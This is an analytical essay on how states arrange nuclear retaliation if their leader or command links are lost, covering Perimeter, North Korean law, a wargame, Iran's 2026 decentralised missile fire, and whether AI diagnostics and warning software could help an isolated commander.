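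According to Surikov, then, Korobushin had advised against the system that Korobushin said existed. The simplest way to reconcile most of this testimony is to suppose that there were two designs. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, says that the Soviets drew up a fully automatic system and then decided it was "absolutely crazy". In the version they built, he says, three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets. This fits Danilevich's and Surikov's memories of a rejected design and Katayev's of a working system, but it does not fit Korobushin's account.

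Katayev's testimony is weaker evidence of human control than it first appears. People decide whether to switch the system on in a crisis, but they do so before the trigger conditions are met, and a fully automatic system could have the same switch.

The better evidence comes from Yarynich, who worked on the system and said that a crew performed the last step. In 1993 Blair described the system as automated, but by 2007 he was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic". Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also concludes that a person must act before the missiles launch. These accounts are not fully independent, since Blair and Hoffman both drew on what Yarynich told them.

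Part of the confusion may come from the last stage. Blair said in 1993 that many Russian missiles, both in silos and on mobile launchers, could be fired automatically. If so, the missiles could respond to the command rocket's broadcast without any action by their own crews, and the officers in the Perimeter bunker would be the only people left who could refuse. In an American Minuteman squadron, the missile crews could prevent a launch, but only if four of the five refused.

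On this evidence, Perimeter is probably a form of predelegation. The leader grants the authority by switching the system on, sensors control when it takes effect, and a crew of three officers makes the decision. But nobody has published the crew's standing orders. If they require a launch whenever the conditions hold, the crew is in the same position as the officer with strict orders in the bunker with two lamps, and release is automatic even though people carry it out.

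Little is known about Perimeter's present state. Sergey Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in 2011 that it was operational. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, their former chief of staff, warned that it might become ineffective after the United States left the treaty that banned intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Such missiles could reach Russian command posts within minutes if based in Europe. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, made a threat on social media that alluded to the Dead Hand but revealed nothing about how the system now works. President Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

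### The American command rockets

The United States had a system much like the Soviet rocket, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System, but without the sensors or the bunker crew. The first version used small rockets in the early 1960s. From 1967 until 1991, a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. Their crews would record the launch message they had received and fire the missile. The transmitter would then repeat the message from high above the surviving forces.

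The system addressed only the loss of communications. If the president had died before giving an order, the crew would have had nothing to record, and no sensor reading could have replaced the order. As far as the public knows, the United States has never built a counterpart to the rest of Perimeter, although some American writers have proposed one.

However, the order did not have to come from a president. For at least part of this period, some American commanders had advance permission to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and a command rocket would have broadcast their order too. The hardware alone therefore does not show who may order a launch. A living Russian leader could also use Perimeter's rockets as a backup way to send orders.

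### North Korea's law of 2022

In North Korea only Kim Jong Un may order nuclear use, so an enemy who killed him might disable the whole arsenal at once. South Korea openly plans precision strikes on the North's leadership and missile launchers, partly to deter an attack. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, written soon after the North passed a new nuclear law in September 2022, sets out five ways Kim could deal with this danger.

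| Model | What happens if Kim is lost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out an order that Kim prepared in advance | The plan is inflexible, and enemies have a strong incentive to strike Kim |
| Devolution, or succession | A named successor decides | The successor might prefer survival to retaliation, or become a rival while Kim is alive |
| Delegation | Officers carry out a strike that Kim has already ordered, with some discretion | Kim might die before giving the order, or give it too early |
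| Predelegation | Military commanders decide, if stated conditions hold | Commanders might misread the situation, and Kim has shown little trust in his generals |
| Hybrid | Commanders of short-range weapons decide, while long-range weapons stay under Kim's strict authority | The risks of predelegation remain, but for fewer units |

The law is closest to the automatic model. Article 3 places the nuclear forces under Kim's "monolithic command" and creates a command organisation, whose members he appoints, to assist him. If the command and control system is "placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately", according to an "operation plan decided in advance".

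38 North's analysts compare this wording to Perimeter but note that the law keeps people involved, because the command organisation assists Kim "in the whole course" from decision to execution. They find nothing in the law that passes authority to a successor. They expect the survivors to transmit a prepared order without reviewing it, which would make the release automatic even though people carry it out.

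In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, however, Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses writes that it may go too far to find delegation or predelegation in the clause. He considers the arrangement similar to Perimeter, which he describes as launching its command missile automatically, and expects North Korea to try to build such a system in the long term. But if a duty crew in fact decides whether to launch that missile, a North Korean copy of Perimeter would be a form of predelegation.

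The immediate retaliation that the law calls for may also conflict with Kim's need for control. 38 North's analysts suggest that under the automatic model, North Korea might store warheads and missiles in separate places under separate chains of command, and Kim would order units to join them during a crisis. If he died before giving that order, the survivors would have to assemble the weapons before they could retaliate.

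North Korea has since practised tactical nuclear strikes. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026), the exercises demonstrate advanced proficiency in nuclear command and control, including the authentication of orders. This is evidence that units can carry out an order they receive, but it does not show what they would do if no order came.

### What "placed in danger" would mean on duty

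Suppose that, during a war with the South, a conventional missile destroys a North Korean communications bunker, but Kim is alive and can be reached by telephone. The attack has clearly put the command system in danger, so on a literal reading the nuclear strike should already be under way. But the same article gives Kim the final decision, so the duty officer at nuclear headquarters would presumably ask him first, which would leave the word "automatically" with very little meaning.

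If the telephone goes dead, the officer has to decide whether an attack is the cause and whether the danger is serious enough for the published clause to apply. The clause does not require a nuclear explosion, proof that Kim has died, or even a loss of contact. A strike on one relay station, a cyber-attack, or a formation of aircraft flying towards Pyongyang might be enough. Lee believes that North Korea's early warning system is weak, which would leave the officer with few independent ways to check.

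The odds that the condition is met depend heavily on how broad it is. In the earlier invented example of a commander who lost contact, the chance of a nuclear attack was only 13%, but the chance of some kind of hostile attack was 86%. An officer told to respond to any attack on the command system could follow the rule correctly and, most of the time, start a nuclear war over a computer intrusion.

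Eisenhower's 1959 instructions were stricter than North Korea's public text because they required a confirmed nuclear attack and lapsed when contact returned. North Korea's operation plan may contain similar rules, but it is secret. An officer who has to apply the public text needs more exact instructions, but its vagueness probably helps Kim because a South Korean planner cannot be sure which targets are safe to hit.

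One solution would be for Kim to judge the danger himself. In 38 North's version of the automatic model, he would release a prepared order when he feared that an attack was about to remove him, leaving officers little to judge. But a surprise attack could kill him before he released the order, and the law is supposed to cover that case. Someone else, or a machine, must therefore decide what counts as danger.

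### The constitution of 2026

North Korea's parliament revised the country's constitution in March 2026. South Korea's government released a copy on 5 May, and North Korea posted the text online in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*). The official version is consistent with the one South Korea had obtained, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026).

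Article 89 of North Korea's constitution gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the post Kim holds. The chairman "may delegate" the power to use these weapons to a central nuclear command organisation, according to the translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*. Neither this article nor the chapter on national defence provides for an automatic strike.

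Many news reports nevertheless claimed that the new constitution required an automatic nuclear strike. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, relying on a *Telegraph* story, quoted an "updated provision" almost identical to the 2022 clause. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* attributed the requirement to the constitution but quoted Article 3 of the nuclear policy law. Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* made the same mistake in its headline, but its text distinguished the two documents.

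The stories followed a briefing by South Korea's intelligence service on 7 May. The Korea Times' *N. Korea dials down hostility toward Seoul in revised constitution* (2026) covers the briefing, focusing on the North's softer language towards the South, and does not mention an automatic strike. The disputed sentence was not new, since the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* quoted it in 2022. Some reports linked the supposed change to the killing of Iran's supreme leader in 2026, but the killing cannot explain a clause written more than three years earlier.

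Analysts disagree about whether Article 89 of North Korea's constitution introduces a new policy. 38 North's *Quick Take*, published after Seoul released the constitution, argues that the article very probably makes public an existing plan, because the power to pass launch authority to the nuclear command had been "on the books for years", particularly in the 2022 law. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) treats the article as a new step towards decentralisation. It argues that North Korea is spreading its weapons across mobile launchers, which could lose contact with headquarters, and that leaving all authority with Kim would allow one strike to disable them. The institute still described the command structure as "more delegative" in its *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026*.

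The institute has the stronger argument about the text. In the 2023 constitution, the article on the chairman's command covered all the armed forces but did not single out the nuclear forces or mention delegation. The 2022 law required the command organisation to assist Kim and gave it no authority of its own, as 38 North's earlier article pointed out. The *Quick Take* is more persuasive about actual practice, because a government can make such plans long before it publishes them, and no public evidence indicates that the plans changed in 2026.

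The institute also writes at one point that Kim "should" delegate, but its own table of the articles has "may". "Should" would instruct Kim to delegate, while "may" leaves him free never to do so. The institute says it is unclear whether he would.

Even if Kim delegates launch authority, it goes to a central body whose members he appoints. They could order a launch if Kim were dead and they were alive in another bunker, but the crew of a mobile launcher that had lost contact with everyone would have no authority to fire unless the body had passed it further down. The institute partly accepts this, calling the option to delegate "necessary but insufficient".

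Article 89 also requires Kim to act while he is alive. He could predelegate the authority, granting it in advance to take effect if contact fails, or he could grant it during a crisis. If a surprise attack killed him before he had done either, nobody would have authority under the article, and the survivors would have only the 2022 law to guide them.

### Declared thresholds

Governments also declare that an attack on their command systems could lead them to use nuclear weapons. Such a declaration describes when the leader might decide to use them, but it gives subordinates no authority and does not set off a launch.

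Russia's current nuclear deterrence policy, which President Putin approved in November 2024, lists the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is enemy action against "critically important state or military facilities" whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The Russian term for "action" is broad enough to cover a cyber-attack. The policy leaves the decision to the president, so it does not authorize a commander who has lost contact with Moscow to fire.

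The 2018 American review of nuclear policy said that the United States might consider nuclear use in "extreme circumstances", including "attacks on U.S. or allied nuclear forces, their command and control", or their warning systems. James Acton criticised this threat. The 2022 review kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" but dropped that list. It referred to deterring "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", which could still include an attack on the command system.

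The Russian wording is narrower than the American wording of 2018 in one respect, because it covers only attacks that would disrupt nuclear retaliation. An attacker may not know whether striking a particular facility would do so, especially if conventional and nuclear forces share it.

North Korea's 2022 law allows nuclear use if an enemy attacks the leadership or the nuclear command system, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. Kim could choose whether to act on this declared threshold. The law's clause on automatic strikes covers much the same kind of attack but requires a strike, leaving no choice to hold back.

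## How people have behaved when command was threatened or lost

Governments from Eisenhower's to Kim Jong Un's have written rules for retaliating without their leader, but these rules are weak evidence of how readily other leaders would delegate authority in a crisis or what their forces would do with it. The best evidence on the leaders' choice comes from a wargame with 580 players. The closest recent case of how forces behave is Iran, whose missile units kept firing after the United States and Israel killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. Iran's weapons were conventional, so only part of that experience applies to nuclear forces.

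### A wargame about a vulnerable command system

Over about two years, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran 115 teams through the same simulated crisis for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", with roles such as head of state and defence minister. The neighbouring "Other State" was equally strong, and both had nuclear weapons.

In the first scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt in a border region of Our State, declared the region its own and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invaded Our State and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the players learned that it was considering using nuclear weapons first.

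The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear attacks. Another learned that Other State had such a weapon against Our State's NC3. A third had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither. The handouts described the weapon and the vulnerability in almost identical words and said nobody knew how long either would last.

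Each team chose from a list of sixteen actions and wrote out its plan, and each player then answered a survey. The researchers compared the groups' choices of action. They also read the plans for signs of delegation, automation and "counterforce" campaigns, which are attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
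|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. If the groups were about equal in size, the 21% was about six teams and the 11% about three. If the cyber weapon had made no difference, the chance that all nine teams would have it was about 1 in 500. But the difference between six teams and three could be due to chance.

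No team's plan gave fear of the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained. One explained that the team "thought NC3 might be compromised". A cabinet that doubts its missiles will launch has less reason to start a nuclear exchange. These results differ from Ashton Carter's 1987 warning that a government might fear for its command system so much that it would consider striking first.

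The cyber weapon made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 39 of the 43 teams whose written plans described a counterforce campaign included a cyber-attack on Other State's NC3. Just over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a Texas National Security Review podcast, Schneider said she had expected uncertainty to be the main danger but now worries more about attackers who feel sure of success.

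### Delegation and automation by the players

Vulnerable teams still wanted to be able to retaliate, and some planned to keep that ability by giving up control. One team would "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another would move its NC3 to "an autonomous level". A third would give lower commanders authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a "successful attack on our NC3", and would tell Other State about this.

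The third team's trigger condition was much broader than Eisenhower's and closer to the one in North Korea's 2022 law. The players had just learned that Other State could disable their NC3 with a computer intrusion, which meant they were telling officers to answer such an intrusion with nuclear weapons.

Another team planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate by itself if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. A submarine crew out of contact could not reliably tell whether the war was lost.

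These plans also dealt only with authority. The vulnerability would cut off Our State's ability to launch, and permission alone would not restore it.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that vulnerability encourages delegation and automation, which make accidental or inadvertent nuclear use more likely. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of the cyber weapon. They write that "many teams" chose these measures, but they give no number for any group in their discussion, so readers cannot compare the vulnerable teams with the others. All the plans to delegate or automate that they quote do come from teams with the vulnerability, and one player wrote that it "incentivized devolution and autonomy of nuclear command".

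### Who the players were

Most of the players (56%) had at least fifteen years of professional experience. They included naval officers in Norway and Argentina, nuclear specialists at Sandia National Laboratories, technologists at Stanford and, for the first scenario only, Indian and Pakistani experts who met in Thailand. But 71% of the players were American, 73% were men and only 16% said they had nuclear expertise.

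Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fairly trustworthy. The percentages are a poor guide to what real cabinets would do, because the players faced no real deaths and no opposing team. Without an opponent, the game could not test whether announcing a dead hand would deter anyone. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful. They say such a weapon is unlikely to exist unless a state has built a highly centralised NC3 with very few backups.

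A game may also exaggerate how readily governments delegate during a crisis. A team could delegate authority in one sentence, while Eisenhower's officials needed more than two years to write and agree on their instructions. The players were all leaders in full contact with their imaginary forces, so nobody played the isolated commander who receives the authority and has to decide whether to use it.

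### Iran's preparations

Iranian planners saw the centralised Iraqi army collapse within weeks of the American invasion in 2003. According to The Soufan Center (2026), the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which answers directly to Iran's supreme leader, responded in 2005 by announcing a decentralised system of command called "mosaic defence".

In September 2008, the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards divided the force into 31 provincial corps, each able to fight in its own area without central authorisation, according to Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026). Michael Connell, an American specialist on Iran's military, warned long before the war that this could lead to unintended escalation, particularly in the Persian Gulf.

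Iran's Revolutionary Guards expected an attack on their leadership and had already delegated authority far down the ranks, according to Reuters' *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say* (2026). A deputy defence minister said that each commander had also named successors three ranks deep. Iran thus combined succession with the conventional equivalent of predelegation. In *Mosaic Defence* (2026), Mohan, a retired Indian air vice marshal, finds no strong public evidence that all 31 commands had ever practised fighting together while cut off from Tehran.

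This supports the idea, suggested by the game, that fear of losing command leads leaders to delegate authority, although Iran did so over about twenty years rather than in a sudden crisis. Other states have responded differently to military weakness. Mohan notes that after its 2025 conflict with India exposed gaps, Pakistan put its conventional missiles under a single new command.

### The first ten days of the war

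The opening strikes on 28 February killed Khamenei, the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the commander of the Guards, according to The National (2026). The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026) estimated that American and Israeli forces had hit more than 2,000 targets by the evening of 1 March.

Iran began firing at the United Arab Emirates almost at once. It reportedly launched 137 missiles and 209 drones at the country on the first day, and attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours, according to Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026).

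On 1 March, two drones reached the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. An Omani security source said that one hit workers' housing and injured one person, and that debris from the other fell near fuel tanks (report archived by Airwars, 2026). When Al Jazeera asked Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about the attacks on Gulf countries that day, he replied, "What happened in Oman was not our choice." He said that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions issued in advance (transcript in Arab Times, *Iran's military units are acting independently*, 2026).

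President Masoud Pezeshkian went further on 7 March, apologising to Iran's neighbours and saying the forces had been acting under a kind of "fire at will" authority after losing their commanders (Tag, 2026, *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand*). The interim leadership council had now told them to stop striking neighbouring countries unless an attack on Iran came from there. Drones and missiles continued to hit Gulf states that day, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Morning Special Report* (2026).

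### Whether "not our choice" was an excuse

Araghchi had good reason to deny responsibility, because Oman was a useful intermediary and blaming isolated units let him avoid both defending the attack and condemning the armed forces. The Middle East Forum argues that the Iranian claims of lost control were political rhetoric. It considers the first day's fire too large and too well coordinated to have come from leaderless units, and points out that Iran had repeatedly threatened before the war to spread any conflict across the region.

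This is strong evidence that Iran planned to attack the Gulf states, but it doesn't show that anyone in Tehran was directing the launches. If all 31 commands had standing instructions to fire at listed targets once a war began, they could have produced a large, simultaneous salvo even if every line to the capital was dead. Araghchi said the units were following instructions from before the attack. The leaders would still be responsible for those instructions, even if a local commander chose the time and the exact target.

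His account has other weaknesses. He said in the same interview that the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets. He could evidently reach somebody in the military, then, though perhaps not the unit that launched the drones. Two days later, the armed forces' General Staff denied that Iran had attacked Oman at all, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran rejects any military attack on Oman amid Gulf conflict* (2026). A prepared excuse would probably have been more consistent. The statements may conflict because officials in Tehran did not know what their units had done, or only because two offices chose different denials.

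The order of 7 March is just as hard to interpret. Some units may not have received it, and others may have ignored it. It is also unclear how firmly the leadership meant it. Fortune (2026) reported that the head of the judiciary, who sat with Pezeshkian on the three-man council, wrote that "intense attacks on these targets will continue". *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that Pezeshkian had retreated by the next day under criticism from hardliners.

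Foreign Minister Araghchi's inability to restrain the Guards also does not prove that they had lost contact with their own commanders. The Guards answered to the supreme leader, not to the president or the foreign minister, so Araghchi may have been describing a force he had never controlled.

### Who controlled the launches later

Outsiders could not easily tell from the pattern of Iran's missile fire whether central command still worked. On 1 March, Israeli officials were unsure whether the limited salvoes reflected a strategy of attrition or failing command, according to Ynet's *Does Iranian missile fire signal attrition strategy or cracks in control?*. An analyst quoted in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* took the continuing barrages as a sign that central command still worked, but units following shared instructions could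 have fired them without it. Mohan says Iran's fire declined from coordinated salvoes to sporadic launches because coordination was weakening. Losing launchers would have had the same effect, and Israel said by mid-March that it had put more than half of Iran's launchers out of action.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The War in Iran* (2026), published on 15 March, judged that the Guards "almost certainly" lacked the command links to run a centrally directed missile campaign, such as one that held back certain weapons for later. This is the firmest outside support for Araghchi's account, but it isn't fully independent, since the institute relied partly on Iranian officials' statements that their units were firing at will.

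The units' response to new orders from Tehran is better evidence, because instructions written before a war can't cover a ceasefire that nobody foresaw. On 8 April, after the United States and Iran agreed to a truce, the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, ordered all units to stop firing, according to India TV (2026). Iran had said that the news would take time to reach them. The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) noted that missiles and drones still struck or threatened several countries that day, and that Kuwait alone reported more than two dozen drones. Slow communication is a plausible explanation, but some of the fire may have been deliberate, because Iran had made its acceptance conditional on an end to attacks against it and its state media were still reporting attacks.

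There are also signs of central control. On 28 March, drones again hit an Omani port, Salalah, and injured a worker, but this time Iran's central military headquarters announced that it had targeted an American support ship well away from the port, according to a report that Airwars collected. In June, Iran fired at Israel soon after an Israeli strike on Beirut. An anonymous source quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Khamenei communication lines disrupted since Iran attacks, report says* thought the response came too fast for the supreme leader to have approved it and attributed it to "pre-established military protocols". Shortly afterwards, the joint command announced that it was halting offensive strikes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Even if that source was right, a central headquarters could by then speak for the whole force.

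Most likely, Iran's leaders decided before the war to strike the Gulf states, and local commanders chose many of the targets in the first days with little supervision. Tehran seems to have recovered some control later. Nobody has published a launch order, an intercepted message or a commander's testimony showing who sent the drones to Duqm, so the claim "not our choice" may have been true, an excuse or both.

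### What applies to nuclear forces

Iran's experience supports the claim made for predelegation that killing the leader and the top commanders need not prevent retaliation. It gives less support to the claim that predelegation deters attack, since the United States and Israel attacked even though Western analysts had written about mosaic defence for more than a decade. They might have been more cautious if the provincial commanders had held nuclear weapons.

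Delegated nuclear strikes would also be hard to stop. Eisenhower's permission ended as soon as a commander could reach the president again, but that limit works only if contact returns and the commander obeys. Iran's government had trouble enforcing a simpler order to hold fire, and could not convince other countries that it had meant what it said. A nuclear power trying to end a war after one unauthorised launch would face the same disbelief.

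The Iranian case is a poor guide to how an isolated commander would interpret silence. Iran's officers knew a war had begun because bombs were falling around them, so they did not have to infer it from a loss of communications. Their decision was also much easier than one to use a nuclear weapon, and officers willing to fire conventional missiles in a war they knew was under way might well refuse a nuclear launch.

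Locks would also prevent an isolated American nuclear crew from choosing a target and firing, as Iranian units apparently did, unless the crew already held the codes.

The risk of a wrongful strike also grows with the number of commanders who hold delegated authority. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance of ordering one during a war, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such strike is about 7% with the seven commanders to whom Eisenhower limited his instructions, and about 27% with 31. A state that fears decapitation still has reason to spread authority widely, because the enemy must find each additional commander.

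Iran's mistakes were also less dangerous than a nuclear state's would be. It fired hundreds of missiles and drones, air defences stopped many of them, and the stray attack on Duqm injured one worker. The foreign minister could disown that attack on television the same day. A single nuclear warhead on the same port could have killed thousands of people, and Oman or its allies might have retaliated before anyone in Tehran could explain.

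## What AI could assess for a commander who is cut off

Unlike Iran's missile officers, an isolated nuclear commander might have no direct sign that a war had begun, only a silent receiver and a few local instruments. AI could in principle help interpret the silence and the instrument readings. No public evidence shows that any country has given such a commander an AI adviser, so any assessment of the idea has to draw on the AI that nuclear commands already use, on proposals, and on tests of AI in other settings.

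### AI in nuclear command in late 2026

The AI known to be in use is narrow, meaning each program does one bounded task. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) lists fault prediction, monitoring and operator training among its uses. Missile-warning systems apply fixed rules to recognise a launch and work out the missile's path, then pass the result to human operators to check. NORAD's Pathfinder program combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can predict and verify.

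The larger ambitions are mostly plans. Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Its present commander, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI integration among several modernisation efforts under way, separately from the renewal of NC3, according to Salem's *STRATCOM*. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Work on AI to defend NC3 against cyber-attack was continuing.

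In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked companies for software to combine satellite, radar, video and intelligence data on space and missile threats. The request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires results within five seconds, with a confidence score and a record of where the data came from. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the software as a tool for missile defence. The request does not mention nuclear command.

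All of this would help a headquarters more than an isolated unit. Pathfinder's sensors send data to NORAD over communications links, and DIU wants "cloud-native" software, a design that usually relies on large data centres. A commander who lost contact would probably lose such tools too. The commander would be left with a program running on the submarine or in the launch centre, using its stored data and whatever the local instruments could still measure.

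### Diagnosing why contact was lost

A crew that has lost contact can still check its equipment's fault codes and power readings, the radio noise on nearby frequencies, the order in which the links failed and the log of recent repairs. A program could compare these with thousands of earlier faults much faster than a tired crew could search the manuals. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes this as a real benefit of AI. Unusual patterns in sensor readings can reveal a failing part, and technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

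Realistic training data exist for this task because equipment also breaks in peacetime, but they may be hard to collect. The maintenance records for Minuteman missiles are spread across about 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* (2026), and the Air Force wants a single AI interface to them. During the 2010 outage at F.E. Warren, a program with the right records might have immediately identified the newly fitted circuit card as the likely cause.

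The best case for giving an isolated commander AI is that it could find a harmless fault that explains the silence. In the earlier invented example of a tense hour with less reliable links, silence meant an 8% chance of a nuclear attack. Suppose that a diagnostic program finds the fault in 90% of harmless failures and wrongly reports one in 5% of attacks. When it reports a fault, the chance of an attack falls from 8% to about 0.5%. The crew can then test the finding by replacing the card. If the link comes back, nobody has to rely on the program's accuracy any longer, and a commander who might have launched learns that the leadership is alive.

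If a good diagnostic program finds no harmless cause, however, the chance of an attack rises to 46%, because the program would usually have found one. That figure assumes that the program can detect most harmless causes, but a local program can't. For example, a burnt-out transmitter on shore leaves no trace in a submarine's fault log. If the program can detect only half of the harmless causes, finding none raises the chance of an attack to about 15%. A crew unaware of this limit could become much more frightened than the evidence warranted.

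The two kinds of error have very different consequences. If the program mistakes attack damage for a fault, the crew spends time on repairs. A hidden submarine has time for that, but a missile silo might not survive the delay. If the program mistakes a fault for an attack, it helps make a trigger condition appear to be met when it isn't. Confusing a fault with a cyber-attack is less serious if the commander may launch only in retaliation for a nuclear attack, since neither would bring that permission into force.

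### Finding a route that still works

Restoring contact would be better than any diagnosis of why it was lost, because a living leader could then decide whether to launch. Published proposals for AI in NC3 concentrate on warning and cover restoring contact much less.

The crew would have its own antennas, a list of frequencies and broadcast times, the predicted positions of satellites and aircraft, and measurements of current radio conditions. A program could rank the possible combinations by how likely they are to make contact. Ordinary radio traffic provides plenty of training data for peacetime and bad weather, but almost none for an atmosphere disturbed by many nuclear explosions, which Ashton Carter thought nobody could predict with confidence.

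Most mistakes in trying to restore contact do little harm, because trying a dead frequency takes the crew only a few minutes. The two serious risks are that a submarine may reveal its position to an enemy by transmitting or raising an antenna, and that a route that seems to work may lead to a station the enemy controls. The authentication codes protect the crew against a false launch order from such a station, but perhaps not against a false report that the capital has been destroyed.

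### Judging whether an attack has occurred

A launch crew on land might still have instruments that measure light, ground shock, air pressure and radiation. A submarine's hydrophones can pick up explosions in the sea, and its radio can search for civilian broadcasts. Aircraft crews can look outside. None of these methods can detect a missile in flight on the other side of the world, so even the most advanced warning software would have little data to analyze.

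Northrop Grumman was developing one such program for the Space Force in 2024. According to Agahi, it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Another proposed program would compare the infrared signal of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Developers can train such programs on real data because states test missiles regularly. Nuclear tests have likewise produced seismic and optical records of explosions, although many are old.

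Assessing an attack means working out who caused an explosion and why, as well as recognising that one occurred. Agahi similarly argues that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether they are a threat. A unit that is cut off knows that context only up to the last message it received. Nobody has data to train AI for this judgement, since no country has ever suffered a nuclear attack on its command system.

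A false alarm could start a nuclear war. Missing a real attack delays retaliation, but continued silence and further explosions would give the commander more chances to notice it.

### How much an alarm should change the commander's mind

Suppose a local AI checks the surviving instruments and raises an alarm in 99% of attacks and in 1% of cases without an attack. In a million of the tense hours in the example, contact fails in 10,890. An attack causes 900 of these failures, and something else causes the other 9,990. The AI raises an alarm in 891 of the first group and about 100 of the second, so the chance of an attack after an alarm is 891 out of 991, or about 90%.

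Suppose the intruder who cut the links also controls the data that reach the AI, so that an alarm is only twice as likely during an attack as otherwise, for example 80% versus 40%. There are then 720 true alarms and 3,996 false ones, so an alarm means about a 15% chance of attack, even though it looks the same on the commander's screen as an alarm based on sound data.

The commander may not know which of these situations he is in. With A for an attack, and q for the chance that an intruder controls the data, the probability of an alarm is:

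P(alarm | A) = (1 − q) × 0.99 + q × 0.80

P(alarm | not A) = (1 − q) × 0.01 + q × 0.40

Putting these into Bayes' rule gives the following results. For simplicity, q is the same whether or not there is an attack.

| Chance that an intruder controls the AI's data | Chance of attack after an alarm | Chance of attack after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 64% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 28% | 1% |
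| 100% | 15% | 3% |

A 10% chance that the data is corrupted makes an alarm much less reliable than it makes an all-clear. Real attacks are rare in the example, so even a small chance of corruption produces many false alarms relative to true ones. A commander who put the chance of corruption at 10% beforehand should raise it to about 35% after an alarm, because a corrupted system raises alarms far more often than an intact one.

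The commander has few ways to find out whether the data are sound, since an intruder will try to stay hidden. A confidence score won't expose tampering if the program calculates it from the same false data, and an intruder who can alter a sensor reading may also be able to alter the record of its origin. Technicians would normally compare one site's readings with another's, but that requires the links that have failed. The 99% and 1% figures would come from tests on unaltered data, so they don't apply once an intruder has changed the data. A 90% figure for an alarm is justified only if its instruments share no route or software with the failed links, and the people who installed the instruments would have to establish that in peacetime.

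### Checking whether an order is genuine

If a message does arrive, the crew can check it using the text, the sealed card and the lock that opens only with the right code. These checks give a yes or a no, which is more useful here than the probability a machine-learning program would give.

AI could add only a judgement about whether the message looks normal, for example in its timing, format and route. Exercises provide many sample messages, but no crew has ever received a genuine wartime order to launch a nuclear missile. A real order after an attack might well look abnormal, because it could come late, from an unfamiliar aircraft and on behalf of a successor. A program trained on exercises might therefore flag it, and the crew might then disobey a lawful order. A reassuring score might also lead a crew to accept a message whose code did not quite match, which would remove the main protection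 against a forged order.

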